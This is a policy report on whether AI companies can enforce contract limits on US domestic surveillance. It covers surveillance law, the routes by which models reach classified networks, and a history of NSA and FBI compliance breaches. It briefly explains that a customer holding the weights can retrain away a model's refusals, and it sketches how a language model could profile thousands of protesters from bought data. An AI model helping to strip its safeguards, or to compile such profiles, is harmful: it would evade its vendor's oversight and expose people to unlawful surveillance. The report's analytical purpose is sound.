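# Can contractual limits on AI for domestic surveillance be enforced?

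## What domestic surveillance means in US law, and how AI reaches classified networks

OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies that build large language models sell them to the US military and intelligence agencies. Some of these companies have tried to rule out using the models for domestic surveillance, which in ordinary speech means a government watching its own population. They have relied on published policies, contract terms, rights of inspection and software that blocks requests. Outsiders can rarely tell whether these limits hold, because much of the work happens on classified networks, which are cut off from the public internet and closed to anyone without a security clearance.

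US law has no single definition of domestic surveillance. What an agency may do depends on whose data it wants, where it collects them, and whether it demands, intercepts or buys them. The agency uses an AI model only afterwards, to analyze data it already holds, so the rules on collection determine much of what it can lawfully feed the model.

### Whom the law protects, and from what

Surveillance law gives the most protection to "U.S. persons". The term covers citizens, lawful permanent residents and organizations formed under US law, according to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026), a think tank's guide to that law. It depends on legal status rather than location, so an American living in Berlin is a U.S. person, but a Brazilian student in Ohio on a visa is not. A promise not to monitor U.S. persons would therefore not cover the student, and a promise not to monitor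 people inside the United States would not cover the American.

The Fourth Amendment forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". Police looking for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant, which a judge issues on probable cause. Brookings notes that, on the prevailing view, the amendment does not cover foreigners abroad. *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, extended the amendment's reach over phone records. Police in Virginia had used a warrant to get Google's location records for phones near a robbed credit union. The Supreme Court held that acquiring such records is a search, even when they cover only a short time and a company holds them. It left a lower court to decide whether that warrant was valid.

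A separate law, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), governs most foreign intelligence surveillance inside the United States. A special court, the FISA Court, rules on the government's applications, mostly in secret. Under Title I, the traditional part of the act, officials identify or describe a target and state under oath the facts indicating that the target is a foreign power or its agent. They also propose "minimization" rules, which limit how the agency keeps, uses and shares information about U.S. persons. The judge hears only from the government and must find probable cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The government can target an American under Title I, but only with an individual order.

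Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, removed the need for an individual court order to target a foreigner abroad. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence sent the court a certification, with procedures for choosing targets, for minimization and for searching the results. Once the court approved it, agencies picked the targets and directed US phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the targets' messages. The judges never saw the targets' names, and a target did not have to be an agent of a foreign power. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), by the anoni.net community, reports an official figure of 349,823 targets for 2025.

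No agency may target an American under Section 702. But if a target in Lisbon emails a cousin in Denver, the cousin's side of the exchange is also stored in the database. This is called incidental collection, and it is lawful. Analysts at the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Counterterrorism Center can later search the database for the cousin by name or phone number without going back to a court. Courts disagree about whether the Constitution requires a warrant for such a search, known as a "U.S. person query". According to Brookings, a federal judge in New York accepted the argument that it does in December 2024, while the FISA Court has rejected it.

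Executive Order 12333 governs intelligence collection that falls outside FISA, much of it overseas. The FISA Court does not approve this collection, and a president can amend the order without Congress. The collection also includes Americans' messages, because they cross foreign networks and reach people abroad. That is why Mike Masnick, founder of the blog Techdirt, said that OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon "absolutely does allow for domestic surveillance" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*).

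The agencies also work under different parts of the US Code. Title 10 generally governs military operations, and Title 50 covers intelligence gathering and covert action, including most CIA and NSA work. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) works under both. Nolan reports that legal scholars have noted an increasingly blurry line between the two. A vendor that excludes Title 50 activity therefore may not keep its model away from data about Americans.

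### Section 702 after its repeal

A sunset clause repealed Section 702 on 12 June 2026, after two short extensions in the spring, but collection continues. The Congressional Research Service explains that a transition rule keeps every existing order and directive in force until it expires. Lawmakers and congressional aides have said that the FISA Court granted a year's authorization in March, but the order remains unpublished. *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026), from the Brennan Center, an advocacy group that wants a warrant requirement, dates the approval to 17 March 2026.

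Communications companies cannot use the lapse to refuse directives. Yahoo tried in 2008, when an earlier version of the law had expired, and the FISA Court ordered it to comply. The Brennan Center puts the fine for refusing a valid directive at $250,000 a day or more. Unlike a phone company under such a directive, an AI company selling a model is a supplier and can at least try to set terms.

Congress had not renewed the law by early December 2026; the anoni.net account, published on 4 December, treats renewal as undecided. Supporters hoped to attach an extension to the annual defence bill (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). The senior Democrats on both intelligence committees wanted the extension passed before the new Congress sits, while Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates opposed any renewal without major reforms (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment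 Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

If no bill passes before the authorization expires in March 2027, the government will generally need a Title I order for each target. It may also look for an alternative. On 6 June 2026, two Republican committee chairs, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies draft, "if necessary", an executive order to fill the gap. What a contract permits would change with each of these outcomes, without renegotiation, if the contract allows whatever the law allows.

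### Data that agencies buy

An agency can also buy data without going to court. Brokers sell "commercially available information", such as phone locations gathered by apps, purchase histories and marketing profiles. In 2018, in *Carpenter v. United States*, the Supreme Court required a warrant before the government could compel a phone company to hand over a customer's location history. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) concluded that the ruling did not apply to purchases. It told Senator Wyden in a memo that its analysts had searched a commercial database for Americans' movements in five investigations over two and a half years, according to *Intelligence Analysts Use US Smartphone Location Data Without Warrants, Memo Says*, a news report reposted by the site Stare Into The Lights My Pretties. *Government Purchases of Private Data* (Tokson, 2024) found that most government bodies that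 have considered the question have also concluded that such purchases don't require a warrant. The FBI was still buying location data in March 2026, according to Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026).

*Chatrie* made that position harder to defend but did not overturn it. Both *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* concerned data that the government had forced a company to produce, and no court has squarely decided whether buying the same data is different, as Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* (2026) points out. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, argue that payment should make no difference. If people do not give up their privacy by using a phone, they do not give it up when a broker sells their data. That seems the better reading of the Court's reasoning, but Laperruque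 and Ringrose do not expect a quick ruling. Immigration and Customs Enforcement maintains that data tied to an advertising ID instead of a phone number raise no constitutional problem, even though analysts can often work out whose ID it is.

People also can't challenge a purchase they don't know about. Federal law enforcement does not routinely disclose what data it buys or how it uses that data, and Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, calls on Congress to require disclosure.

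### What a language model adds

Suppose an agency wants to know who attended a protest march. It buys a file of phone locations from a data broker, each listed under an advertising ID. Google's Location History, the service at issue in *Chatrie*, logged a phone's location about 720 times a day and could place it within 20 metres. At that rate, 10,000 phones would produce 216 million points in thirty days, though a broker's file may well be sparser. Ordinary software has long been able to pick out the phones that were at the march and find where each one was at night.

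Property records can link a night-time address to a household. After that, the work used to be slow, because an analyst had to read court filings, local news, years of social media posts and perhaps a marketing profile, and decide each time whether the record was about the right person. Assuming four hours per person, which may be too low for a full profile, 10,000 marchers would take twenty analysts a year. A language model can do the reading for thousands of people in parallel and write a page on each, with their employer, church, clinic visits and travelling companions. Some pages will be wrong, and nobody will have time to check them all.

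In this example the agency has used only purchased data and public records, so on its own reading of the law it has not needed a warrant. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Nolan that buying data in bulk and having AI analyse them may amount to mass surveillance in effect, and that current law does not prohibit it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also said that the law lags behind what AI can do. Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, sees the Pentagon's access to commercial language models as a powerful surveillance tool that it could use on Americans. In the past, no statute had to forbid agencies from profiling every marcher, largely because they could not spare the analysts to do it.

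For intercepted messages, the rules on U.S. person queries apply to search terms that are likely to identify an American, such as a name or a phone number. An analyst who asks a model to summarize everyone a target in Lisbon has written to this year uses no such term, but the answer may still include a profile of the target's cousin in Denver. It is unclear whether the rules cover this kind of request. EPIC's *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026), a briefing from a privacy group, warns that the government wants to use AI on both brokered data and Section 702 data. AI could also help agencies follow the rules, if whoever instructs the model has it quickly mask Americans' names in a file before any analyst opens it.

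### Four ways into a classified network

A language model is a large file of learned numbers, called weights, and the servers that run it. How much a vendor can know or prevent depends on who holds the file and who operates the servers.

A vendor keeps the most control when it runs the model itself, in a cloud region built for classified work. Agency staff send requests and get answers, while the weights stay with the vendor. The vendor can update the model, filter the traffic, keep logs and, in principle, close an account. But the servers often belong to a separate cloud company with its own government contract, and any vendor employee who wants to read the logs needs a clearance and the agency's consent.

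Many agencies instead use a model through a contractor's platform. Anthropic's Claude models became available to defence and intelligence users this way in late 2024, through the data-analysis company Palantir and on Amazon's cloud. The contractor decides which databases the model can draw on and what the user sees. The AI company may have an agreement only with the contractor, in which case a limit on surveillance binds the agency only if the contractor writes it into its own agreement with the agency. Requests can also lose their context before they reach the model. For example, an instruction to summarize twelve documents is the same whether they describe a smuggling ring or a church group.

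Some classified work takes place on networks with no outside connection, where the vendor may have to deliver a copy of the model's weights. The agency, or a contractor acting for it, then controls the model. Any refusals the vendor trained into the model remain, but someone with full access to the weights can remove them by retraining it. Filters and monitoring work only if the customer installs them and leaves them running. The vendor cannot see the model's traffic or shut it off. Its remaining leverage is mostly commercial, since it can decline to supply the next version.

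Under any of the three arrangements above, the vendor may also send engineers with clearances to work alongside the agency's staff, connecting the model to the agency's systems and fixing what breaks. These engineers give the vendor no additional control over the weights, but they may be its only employees who see what the agency is doing. Secrecy law still applies to them outside the agency, so an engineer who sees something troubling may have no lawful way to describe it to the vendor's executives.

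### What enforcement would take

Vendors have four ways to limit how customers use their models. A usage policy is the vendor's own list of prohibited uses, and it binds a government buyer only if the contract makes it binding. A contract clause is a term that both sides have signed. It may prohibit a particular use, or it may allow "any lawful use", which adds no limits beyond existing law. An audit right lets the vendor or its representative inspect records of how the customer has used the model. Technical controls act on the model directly. They include trained refusals, monitoring, and classifiers, which are programs that label requests or answers as allowed or prohibited. Vendors call these controls together a safety stack. Nolan reports that OpenAI has said its limits for the Pentagon rest on contract language and on technical systems that it still planned to build.

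For any of these to stop the profiling of the marchers, five conditions matter:

1. The limit clearly forbids the use. A ban on "unlawful surveillance" would not obviously cover bought data.
2. Someone with an interest in enforcing the limit sees what is happening, on a network built to keep outsiders from seeing.
3. Someone can stop it, by blocking the request or withdrawing the model.
4. A remedy follows, such as damages, termination or a court order, and it costs the agency enough to matter.
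5. The limit survives pressure. A government that dislikes a clause can demand its removal, buy from a competitor or punish the supplier.

A strong enforcement tool can partly make up for a weak one. A classifier that reliably blocked requests to compile the profiles would work even if the vendor never learned of the requests. But these tools also tend to weaken together. When the model moves from the vendor's cloud to a copy on an isolated network, the vendor can no longer see the traffic or shut the model off, and it has little evidence to bring to court.

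## How intelligence agencies kept to legal limits, 1945 to 2019

Congress and the courts set limits on US intelligence agencies long before AI companies tried to, and they have powers that no supplier has. A judge, for example, can demand sworn reports and cut an agency off from its own data. The public record is fullest for the NSA, which intercepts communications, because a Senate committee, several inspectors general and the FISA Court have all examined it. Their findings cover only the breaches that someone noticed, so they probably understate how often the NSA broke the limits.

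### Telegrams and watch lists, 1945 to 1975

Wartime censorship had given the US military access to international telegrams. In August 1945 the Army's codebreakers asked RCA, ITT and Western Union to keep supplying copies in peacetime. The Communications Act of 1934 restricted what carriers could disclose, and company lawyers warned that the arrangement was probably illegal. The companies took part anyway, but their executives wanted a promise that nobody would prosecute them. Defense Secretary James Forrestal gave assurances in 1947. His successor renewed them in 1949, and the companies apparently never asked for them again.

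The NSA inherited the project, code-named SHAMROCK, soon after its founding in 1952. In SHAMROCK's last two or three years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month, according to the Senate's Church Committee in its *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976). The committee thought SHAMROCK was probably the largest interception programme ever to affect Americans.

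NSA analysts also searched international messages for names supplied by the FBI, the CIA, the Secret Service and other agencies. These watch lists began in the early 1960s, and from 1967 they grew to include antiwar and civil rights activists, as officials looked for foreign influence behind domestic protests. A charter of July 1969 named the project MINARET and required staff to keep any mention of the NSA out of the resulting reports. The NSA's governing directive confined it to foreign communications, but its officials took that to include any message with one end abroad. The lists carried about 1,650 American names between 1967 and 1973, roughly 450 of them in connection with drugs, according to testimony by the agency's director, Lew Allen, in the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1975). An NSA history released in 2013 showed that Church's name had been on a list.

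The Justice Department learned of the watch lists in 1973, while prosecuting members of the Weather Underground, a militant group. Attorney General Elliot Richardson told the NSA to stop fulfilling requests from the FBI and the Secret Service for Americans' messages. SHAMROCK continued until Church's investigators arrived. In *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, L. Britt Snider recalls that he was 30 and had one colleague when he was given the job of investigating what was considered the most secretive agency. An early clue was a document showing that the CIA had given the NSA office space in New York for copying telegrams. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger closed SHAMROCK in May 1975.

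Nobody was prosecuted over either project. Congress responded by creating permanent intelligence committees and, in 1978, by passing FISA, which established the FISA court. For thirty years, the three telegraph companies could have ended SHAMROCK at any time by refusing to hand over the telegrams, and their lawyers had advised them to refuse. They had more control than an AI company has over a model on an isolated network.

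### Stellar Wind, 2001 to 2007

Congress had made FISA and the criminal wiretap law the only lawful ways to intercept communications inside the United States. On 4 October 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to work outside FISA. Under the programme, code-named Stellar Wind, the agency intercepted international calls and emails without warrants when it believed one party had links to al-Qaeda. It also gathered phone and internet records in bulk. Several large phone companies cooperated, but Qwest refused.

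John Yoo, a lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, wrote the legal justification for the programme. He reasoned that FISA could not restrict the President's power to order warrantless surveillance for national security, and that courts should read the statute to avoid a conflict with that power. For the first year and a half he was the only lawyer in that office who knew about the programme, and the White House would not let the NSA's lawyers read his opinion. The Justice Department's inspector general called this reliance on a single lawyer "extraordinary and inappropriate" in the Inspectors General's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009).

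Yoo's successors found serious errors in his work. In March 2004 James Comey, the acting Attorney General, refused to certify the programme, and Bush renewed it with the White House counsel's signature instead. Comey, the director of the FBI and other senior officials prepared to resign, and Bush then agreed to changes. All of this happened in secret, and the public learned of the warrantless interception only when the *New York Times* reported it in December 2005. By contrast, members of Congress had read in the newspapers about Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon data-mining project, and Congress cut off its funding in 2003.

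The government moved the programme under FISA Court orders in stages, finishing in early 2007. Congress then authorised much of the interception by law, eventually under Section 702, and in 2008 gave the phone companies immunity from lawsuits. The inspectors general interviewed more than 200 people for their review. Democracy Now!'s *Gov't Report* (2009) lists some who refused, including Yoo, former Attorney General John Ashcroft and former CIA director George Tenet. A fuller version of the Justice Department's part of the review came out only after the *New York Times* sued for it, according to the department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG).

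### The phone-records alert list, 2006 to 2009

The NSA's bulk collection of phone records came under court orders in May 2006. Every day, phone companies sent the agency records of who had called whom and when, mostly for Americans who were not suspected of anything. The court allowed this on condition that analysts search the records only with approved phone numbers. Approval required facts giving rise to a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number was linked to particular terrorist groups.

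The agency also kept an "alert list" of phone numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. Each day a computer compared the list with the incoming records and flagged any match. Of the 17,835 numbers on the list in January 2009, 1,935, or 11%, had met the court's standard, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009). An internal NSA document lists the other 15,900 as lacking approval. The agency had therefore breached the court's orders every day since the collection began.

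In its reports to the court, the NSA had said the opposite. In August 2006 the agency told the judges that every foreign number then on the list had passed the test, and it repeated this in similar words until December 2008. An NSA lawyer had circulated the first draft and asked colleagues to check that everything in it was true. The people who knew how the list worked did not correct him. The agency later admitted that "there was no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the system.

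Justice Department officials discovered the problem almost by chance. The U.S. government's *Memorandum of US* (2009) recounts that they discussed the alert list with NSA staff at a briefing on 9 January 2009 and notified the court six days later. The NSA explained that some staff had thought the restrictions applied only to "archived" data, which did not include records that had just arrived. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity", since the NSA itself decided when to archive a record. His answer matters for anyone drafting a limit on AI, because the agency's lawyers had approved the practice by giving a technical meaning to an ordinary word in the order.

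Software fixes also failed at first. By April 2008, 31 analysts had searched the phone records with 2,373 unapproved foreign numbers without realizing which database they were in. The NSA retrained them and changed the search tool so that analysts had to deliberately switch on access to the phone records. One analyst who had not installed the new version made five more improper searches, and two others used another 280 unapproved numbers despite the new tool. In a separate case before the court, the NSA had found that a filter meant to prevent over-collection had not worked since its site went live six months earlier. Walton refused to accept new software as proof that the agency had solved the problem.

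On 2 March 2009 he barred the NSA from searching the phone records without the court's permission in each case, except to meet an imminent threat to life. The agency had to report any such emergency search by five o'clock on the next business day. It could keep collecting records because the government had sworn that they were vital. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Primary Order* (2009), similar controls were still in force in July. The judges restored normal access that September.

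### Wholly domestic messages, 2008 to 2011

Two years later, the court learned of a larger misunderstanding. The NSA intercepted about 9% of its Section 702 internet messages "upstream", on the cables that carry internet traffic, instead of getting them from email and cloud companies. The upstream equipment collected whole "transactions", which could bundle many messages together. If one message in a bundle mentioned a target's email address or other identifier, the NSA kept them all. The judges had believed that the equipment picked out only individual messages to, from or mentioning such an identifier.

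The government disclosed this practice in a letter dated 2 May 2011. It had begun before the court first approved collection under Section 702 in 2008. Judge John Bates asked how many messages between people inside the United States the NSA had gathered in this way. To answer, NSA staff had to review by hand a sample of 50,440 of the 13.25 million transactions from the first half of 2011. The sample included 5,081 bundles, ten of which contained at least one wholly domestic message. Scaled up, that gave an estimate of 2,000 to 10,000 such bundles a year.

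The NSA had not checked the transactions containing a single message, which made up about 90% of the total. It said only that domestic messages should be no more common among them than among transactions that bundled several messages. Bates applied the rate found in the bundles, ten in 5,081 (0.197%), and estimated that the single-message transactions included about 23,000 domestic messages in six months, or up to 46,000 a year. He added in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of 3 October 2011 that nobody could know the true number, because the collection was too large to review in full. On his estimate, an error rate of about one in 500 still meant collecting tens of thousands of private messages a year.

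Bates counted this as the government's third substantial misrepresentation about a major collection programme in less than three years. The other two concerned the alert list and the bulk collection of internet communications records. The internet programme had gathered data outside the court's orders since its first authorization in 2004, and the NSA did not detect this until it finished a full technical review in August 2009. Almost every record the programme generated included some data the court had not authorized.

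He ruled that the NSA's handling of the bundles violated both FISA and the Fourth Amendment. The law gave the government 30 days to fix the problem, and Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court records show that new restrictions took effect on 31 October. The agency had to isolate the riskiest bundles and delete most upstream data within two years instead of five. Its analysts could no longer search upstream data using an American's name, email address or phone number. They also had to document certain decisions about what they used, and a Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court opinion explains that auditors could later check those notes. In 2012 the NSA decided to purge the upstream data it had collected before the change.

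### The 2012 audit and personal misuse

In an internal audit from May 2012, the NSA counted 2,776 breaches of surveillance rules or court orders in the year to March 2012 at its headquarters and other sites in the Washington area. Edward Snowden, a former contractor, leaked the audit, and the *Washington Post* published it in August 2013. Many of the breaches involved a foreign target who had travelled to the United States while the NSA was still intercepting his phone. Most were unintended, and some were almost impossible to avoid.

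The total counts incidents, though, and one incident could affect many people. According to another leaked document, the NSA intercepted a large number of calls from Washington because a programming error confused the city's area code, 202, with Egypt's country code, 20.

Deliberate misuse for personal reasons seems to have been much rarer. In September 2013 George Ellard, the agency's inspector general, told Senator Chuck Grassley that his office had confirmed 12 cases since the start of 2003. Most concerned partners, former partners or other acquaintances. On his first day with access to the system, one member of the armed forces searched for six email addresses belonging to an American former girlfriend. An employee who suspected her husband of an affair targeted a foreign phone number she had found in his phone. Several people resigned before the agency could discipline them, and none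 faced prosecution.

Ellard's figure is a minimum. Some of these cases were discovered only because the employee confessed, for instance in a polygraph interview. An analyst who searched for a neighbour once and told no one might never be counted.

### Barred searches and the end of "about" collection, 2011 to 2017

The 2011 ban on searching upstream data for Americans was formally in force for more than five years, but on 24 October 2016 government lawyers told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that NSA analysts had been breaking it far more often than the judges knew. According to Judge Rosemary Collyer's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2017), the NSA's inspector general had already found improper searches from the first three months of 2015, in a report dated 7 January 2016. Officials did not mention his findings at a hearing on 4 October 2016, and Collyer accused the agency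 of an institutional "lack of candor".

Part of the cause was that some search tools covered several databases at once and included upstream data unless analysts excluded it each time. By March 2017 the NSA still had not finished listing the systems that held upstream data and the tools that could search it.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reported that the NSA checked six months of searches made with a separate tool and estimated that about 85% broke the rules. That estimate covers only searches for Americans abroad whom the government had already approved as surveillance targets, not all of the agency's searches. The problem had begun around 2012, and the NSA could not estimate how many improper searches its analysts had made since then.

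Under a safeguard from 2011, the court allowed only specially trained analysts to open the riskiest bundles of messages, but nobody had received the training. Collyer also found that the FBI had given private contractors more access to raw FISA data than its rules allowed. An agreement between two agencies covered that access, and she presumed FBI lawyers had drafted or reviewed it. She wrote that the agreement could not override the court-approved rules. Nobody told the court about the practice until 2016.

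In March 2017 the NSA stopped "about" collection, in which it intercepted messages that merely mentioned a target. This removed the main source of unrelated domestic messages, and the agency agreed to delete most of its older upstream data. Collyer approved the revised programme on 26 April. In return, NSA analysts regained permission to search the new, narrower upstream data for information about Americans. *Release of the FISC Opinion Approving the 2016 Section 702 Certifications* (2017), from ODNI, the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, describes the improper searches as inadvertent and stresses that the NSA reported them itself.

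### Phone records under the USA FREEDOM Act, 2015 to 2019

Snowden's leaks also exposed the bulk phone-records programme, which Congress replaced with a narrower one through the USA FREEDOM Act in 2015. Phone companies now kept the records. With a court order, the NSA could get the call records of an approved target and of everyone those records showed in contact with the target. The NSA still collected more than 500 million records from 40 targets in 2017, according to official figures, which include duplicates.

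On 28 June 2018 the NSA (2018) announced that it had begun deleting every call record it had obtained under the act since 2015. Some months earlier its analysts had noticed "technical irregularities" in data from phone companies. The companies had sent some records that the agency had no authority to receive, and it could not reliably separate those from the rest. The EFF (2018), a digital rights group, objected that the NSA had repeatedly blamed its legal failures on technical problems supposedly beyond its control.

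A second batch of unauthorized records arrived that October, after the agency thought it had fixed the cause. The NSA suspended the programme in early 2019. That August, the Trump administration confirmed the shutdown and asked Congress to preserve the legal authority, but Congress let it lapse in March 2020. A federal privacy board found that the programme had cost about $100 million and produced 15 intelligence reports. This poor value probably made the programme easier to give up. By contrast, when the court found breaches in programmes that officials considered vital, it generally let collection continue while the agency fixed the problems.

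### Which failures a contract could address

These cases involve four kinds of failure, and a contract clause would help with some much more than others.

Deliberate evasion, as in SHAMROCK and MINARET, would be the hardest to prevent. Officials who hide a project from Congress and keep their agency's name off its reports will not tell a supplier that they have broken its terms. A written ban might give an uneasy employee something to cite, or make it harder for the supplier's executives to cooperate. But these seem like weak safeguards, given that the telegraph companies took part in SHAMROCK despite their own lawyers' warnings.

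The wording of a contract matters when the government secretly reinterprets the law, as it did for Stellar Wind. If the contract permits any lawful use, an opinion like Yoo's changes what the agency may do under it, and the supplier may never see the opinion. A clause that directly forbids specific conduct, such as compiling profiles of people in the United States from bulk data, does not depend on how government lawyers interpret FISA. They could still read the clause narrowly, as the NSA's lawyers did with "archived", but the supplier could argue from the contract's own text if it learned of the breach.

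Most of the breaches after 2006 happened because nobody fully understood the systems involved, and this is probably the problem that contracts could do most to reduce. A supplier could insist on tests before launch, settings that exclude restricted data by default, labels showing where each record came from, and a deadline for reporting errors. The FISA Court pressed the NSA for several of these measures after breaches had occurred. On a classified network, the agency would still have to carry them out, and the case of the untrained analysts in 2017 shows how easily an agency can fail to apply a required safeguard.

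To limit misuse by individual employees, a contract could require personal log-ins, a record of every search and regular checks of those records. These terms should be relatively easy to agree on, because the agency has its own reasons to catch an employee who spies on a former girlfriend. They would do little about searches ordered by a manager.

The agencies can fairly point out that most of the incidents on record since 2006 were unintentional, that many came to light because government officials reported them, and that the court did force changes. Collyer approved the 2017 programme "in large measure" because of the oversight that the agencies and the Justice Department carried out themselves. The internal audit that found 2,776 incidents shows that the agency was at least tracking them. None of the published findings from these years describes a political watch list like MINARET's.

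But the self-reporting was often late. In 2017 Collyer criticized delays of eleven months in one notice and five months in another. The court depends on such notices because it cannot check compliance independently, as *FISA Violations*, a summary of its opinions, points out. The label "unintentional" is also broad enough to include violations based on a reading of the court's order that the NSA's own lawyers had approved. And an accidental breach can affect more people than a deliberate one. The 12 employees in Ellard's letter looked up a few dozen people at most, while the upstream equipment may have collected 46,000 domestic messages a year.

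If the agencies are right that honest error is the main problem, a supplier's best source of information would be the agencies' own compliance staff, and the supplier's contract should require those staff to notify it of violations. The FISA Court was entitled by law to such notice and still waited years for it, as the table shows. The table gives the time from when each practice began, or when the rule it broke took effect, until someone outside the agency learned of the practice.

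| Case | Kind of failure | Time to detection | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK | Deliberate evasion | About 30 years | Closed in 1975; FISA followed in 1978 |
| MINARET | Deliberate evasion | About 6 years after the lists grew in 1967 | Stopped in 1973; FISA followed in 1978 |
| Stellar Wind | Secret legal reinterpretation | Just over 4 years, until press reports | Moved under court orders by 2007; Congress then legalized much of it |
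| Phone-records alert list | Poorly understood system | 2 years 8 months | Routine access cut off for about six months |
| Bulk internet records | Poorly understood system | About 5 years | Collection lapsed, then resumed under new rules in 2010 |
| Wholly domestic messages | Poorly understood system | At least 2 years 8 months | New limits in 2011; older data purged |
| Personal misuse | Individual misuse | Varied; some cases emerged only by confession | Resignations and discipline; no prosecutions |
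| Barred searches of upstream data | Poorly understood system | About 5 years for the full scale | "About" collection ended in 2017; most older data deleted |
| USA FREEDOM Act phone records | Poorly understood system | Over 2 years | Records deleted from 2018; programme shut down in 2019 |

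## FBI searches of Americans' communications, 2018 to 2026

A clause restricting surveillance with an AI model would mostly govern what an agency does with data it already holds. The FBI has had written limits of this kind since 2018, when Congress required separate rules for searching messages collected under Section 702. Justice Department lawyers audit the searches, the FISA Court reviews the results, and the government publishes yearly totals. This has probably produced more figures than any other limit on the use of stored data, though most of them are based on the FBI's own logs.

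### How a search works

Suppose an FBI analyst wants to know whether a man in Ohio has been in touch with a suspected foreign spy. She enters his phone number in a system that can search several databases at once. If she includes Section 702 data, the system returns any stored messages that match. She may see the text, or only details such as who wrote to whom and when. The search intercepts nothing new, and no judge approves it. The New York ruling that such searches need a warrant is on appeal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*.

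Staff at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog, reviewed these searches when the board had too few members to vote on the findings. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) sets out three tests for every search. The analyst must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts that make a useful result likely, and frame the search so that it doesn't pull in unrelated material, as a common surname would. Extra rules apply to U.S. person queries.

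The FBI can search only messages from targets relevant to its own open national security investigations. In 2025, about 3% of all Section 702 targets, or roughly 10,600, met that condition. According to an FBI letter to Congress reported in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025*, 28% of the FBI's U.S. person queries returned Section 702 data in 2025, down from 38% in 2024.

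Analysts can also run many terms together as a "batch job", with one written reason for all of them. For example, if soldiers find a terrorist's phone with fifty contacts, an analyst can check all fifty numbers at once. Each number must pass the three tests on its own. If two fail, auditors count all fifty as violations, so one bad decision can produce a very large number of violations.

### The 278,000 improper searches

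In May 2023 the government released a FISA Court opinion from April 2022 that put the FBI's improper searches at more than 278,000. Most press accounts dated them to 2020 and early 2021. The total is a count of searches, not people, and batch jobs, which run many searches at once, probably inflated it. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reports that Justice Department reviewers traced tens of thousands of violations between 2019 and 2021 to batch jobs.

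In one case, an analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, on the theory that the campaign was a target of foreign influence. Reviewers found a sufficient foreign link for only eight of the search terms. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) lists other improper FBI searches, including searches for members of Congress, a congressional chief of staff, journalists and political commentators. According to Nextgov/FCW, the FBI has also admitted improper searches for people involved in the January 2021 Capitol riot and people arrested during the 2020 racial justice protests.

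Justice Department auditors found that violations often happened because FBI staff misunderstood the tests. In MINARET, by contrast, officials compiled lists of activists and hid the project. But an analyst who misunderstands the tests can still end up reading a protester's email. Until 2022, FBI staff did not have to repeat their training every year, and Justice Department trainers visited each field office only about once every three years.

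### A court order the FBI never sought

In 2018 Congress also required the FBI to get an order from the FISA Court before reading the messages found by a narrow group of searches for Americans. The requirement applied only when an agent on an ordinary criminal case searched solely for evidence of a crime. It had an exception for emergencies and did not cover searches for foreign intelligence.

As of September 2023, the FBI had never asked for such an order, although the government had reported a handful of searches that required one. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the FBI "never complied" in the six years that the requirement lasted (*Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein*, 2026). The known breaches are few, but there is no known case in which the requirement worked.

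Whether an agent needed a court order depended on the purpose of the search, which outsiders could judge mainly from the agent's own account. If the agent described the search as seeking foreign intelligence, no order was necessary. A contract clause that forbids using a model "for" domestic surveillance would have the same weakness, because the agency itself would state what each use was for.

In April 2024 Congress replaced the requirement with a ban on searches made only to find evidence of a crime. The ban has exceptions for threats to life and for material the government must preserve or hand over in litigation. The FBI logged 114 such searches in its 2024 counting year and 1,081 in 2025, though the later figure may include some repeats. It told PCLOB that it had more material to disclose to defendants in 2025. The Justice Department has reported no improper search of this type since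 the ban took effect. Still, the roughly ninefold rise means that the FBI is using the exceptions far more.

### New defaults and approvals

For years, the FBI's main search system included Section 702 data in searches unless the analyst excluded it. Many analysts searched Americans' messages without intending to, much as NSA staff had with tools that included upstream data by default. In the summer of 2021, the FBI changed the default so that analysts had to opt in to searching Section 702 data.

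The FBI made 3,171,012 U.S. person queries in the six months before the change and 223,041 in the six months after, a drop of 93%. The drop had other causes besides the new default. One user had made almost all of the earlier queries, running several enormous batches to look for possible American victims of a Russian cyber threat. In June 2021 the FBI also began requiring a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 terms or more. The new setting probably did reduce accidental searches, but it's impossible to tell from these totals by how much.

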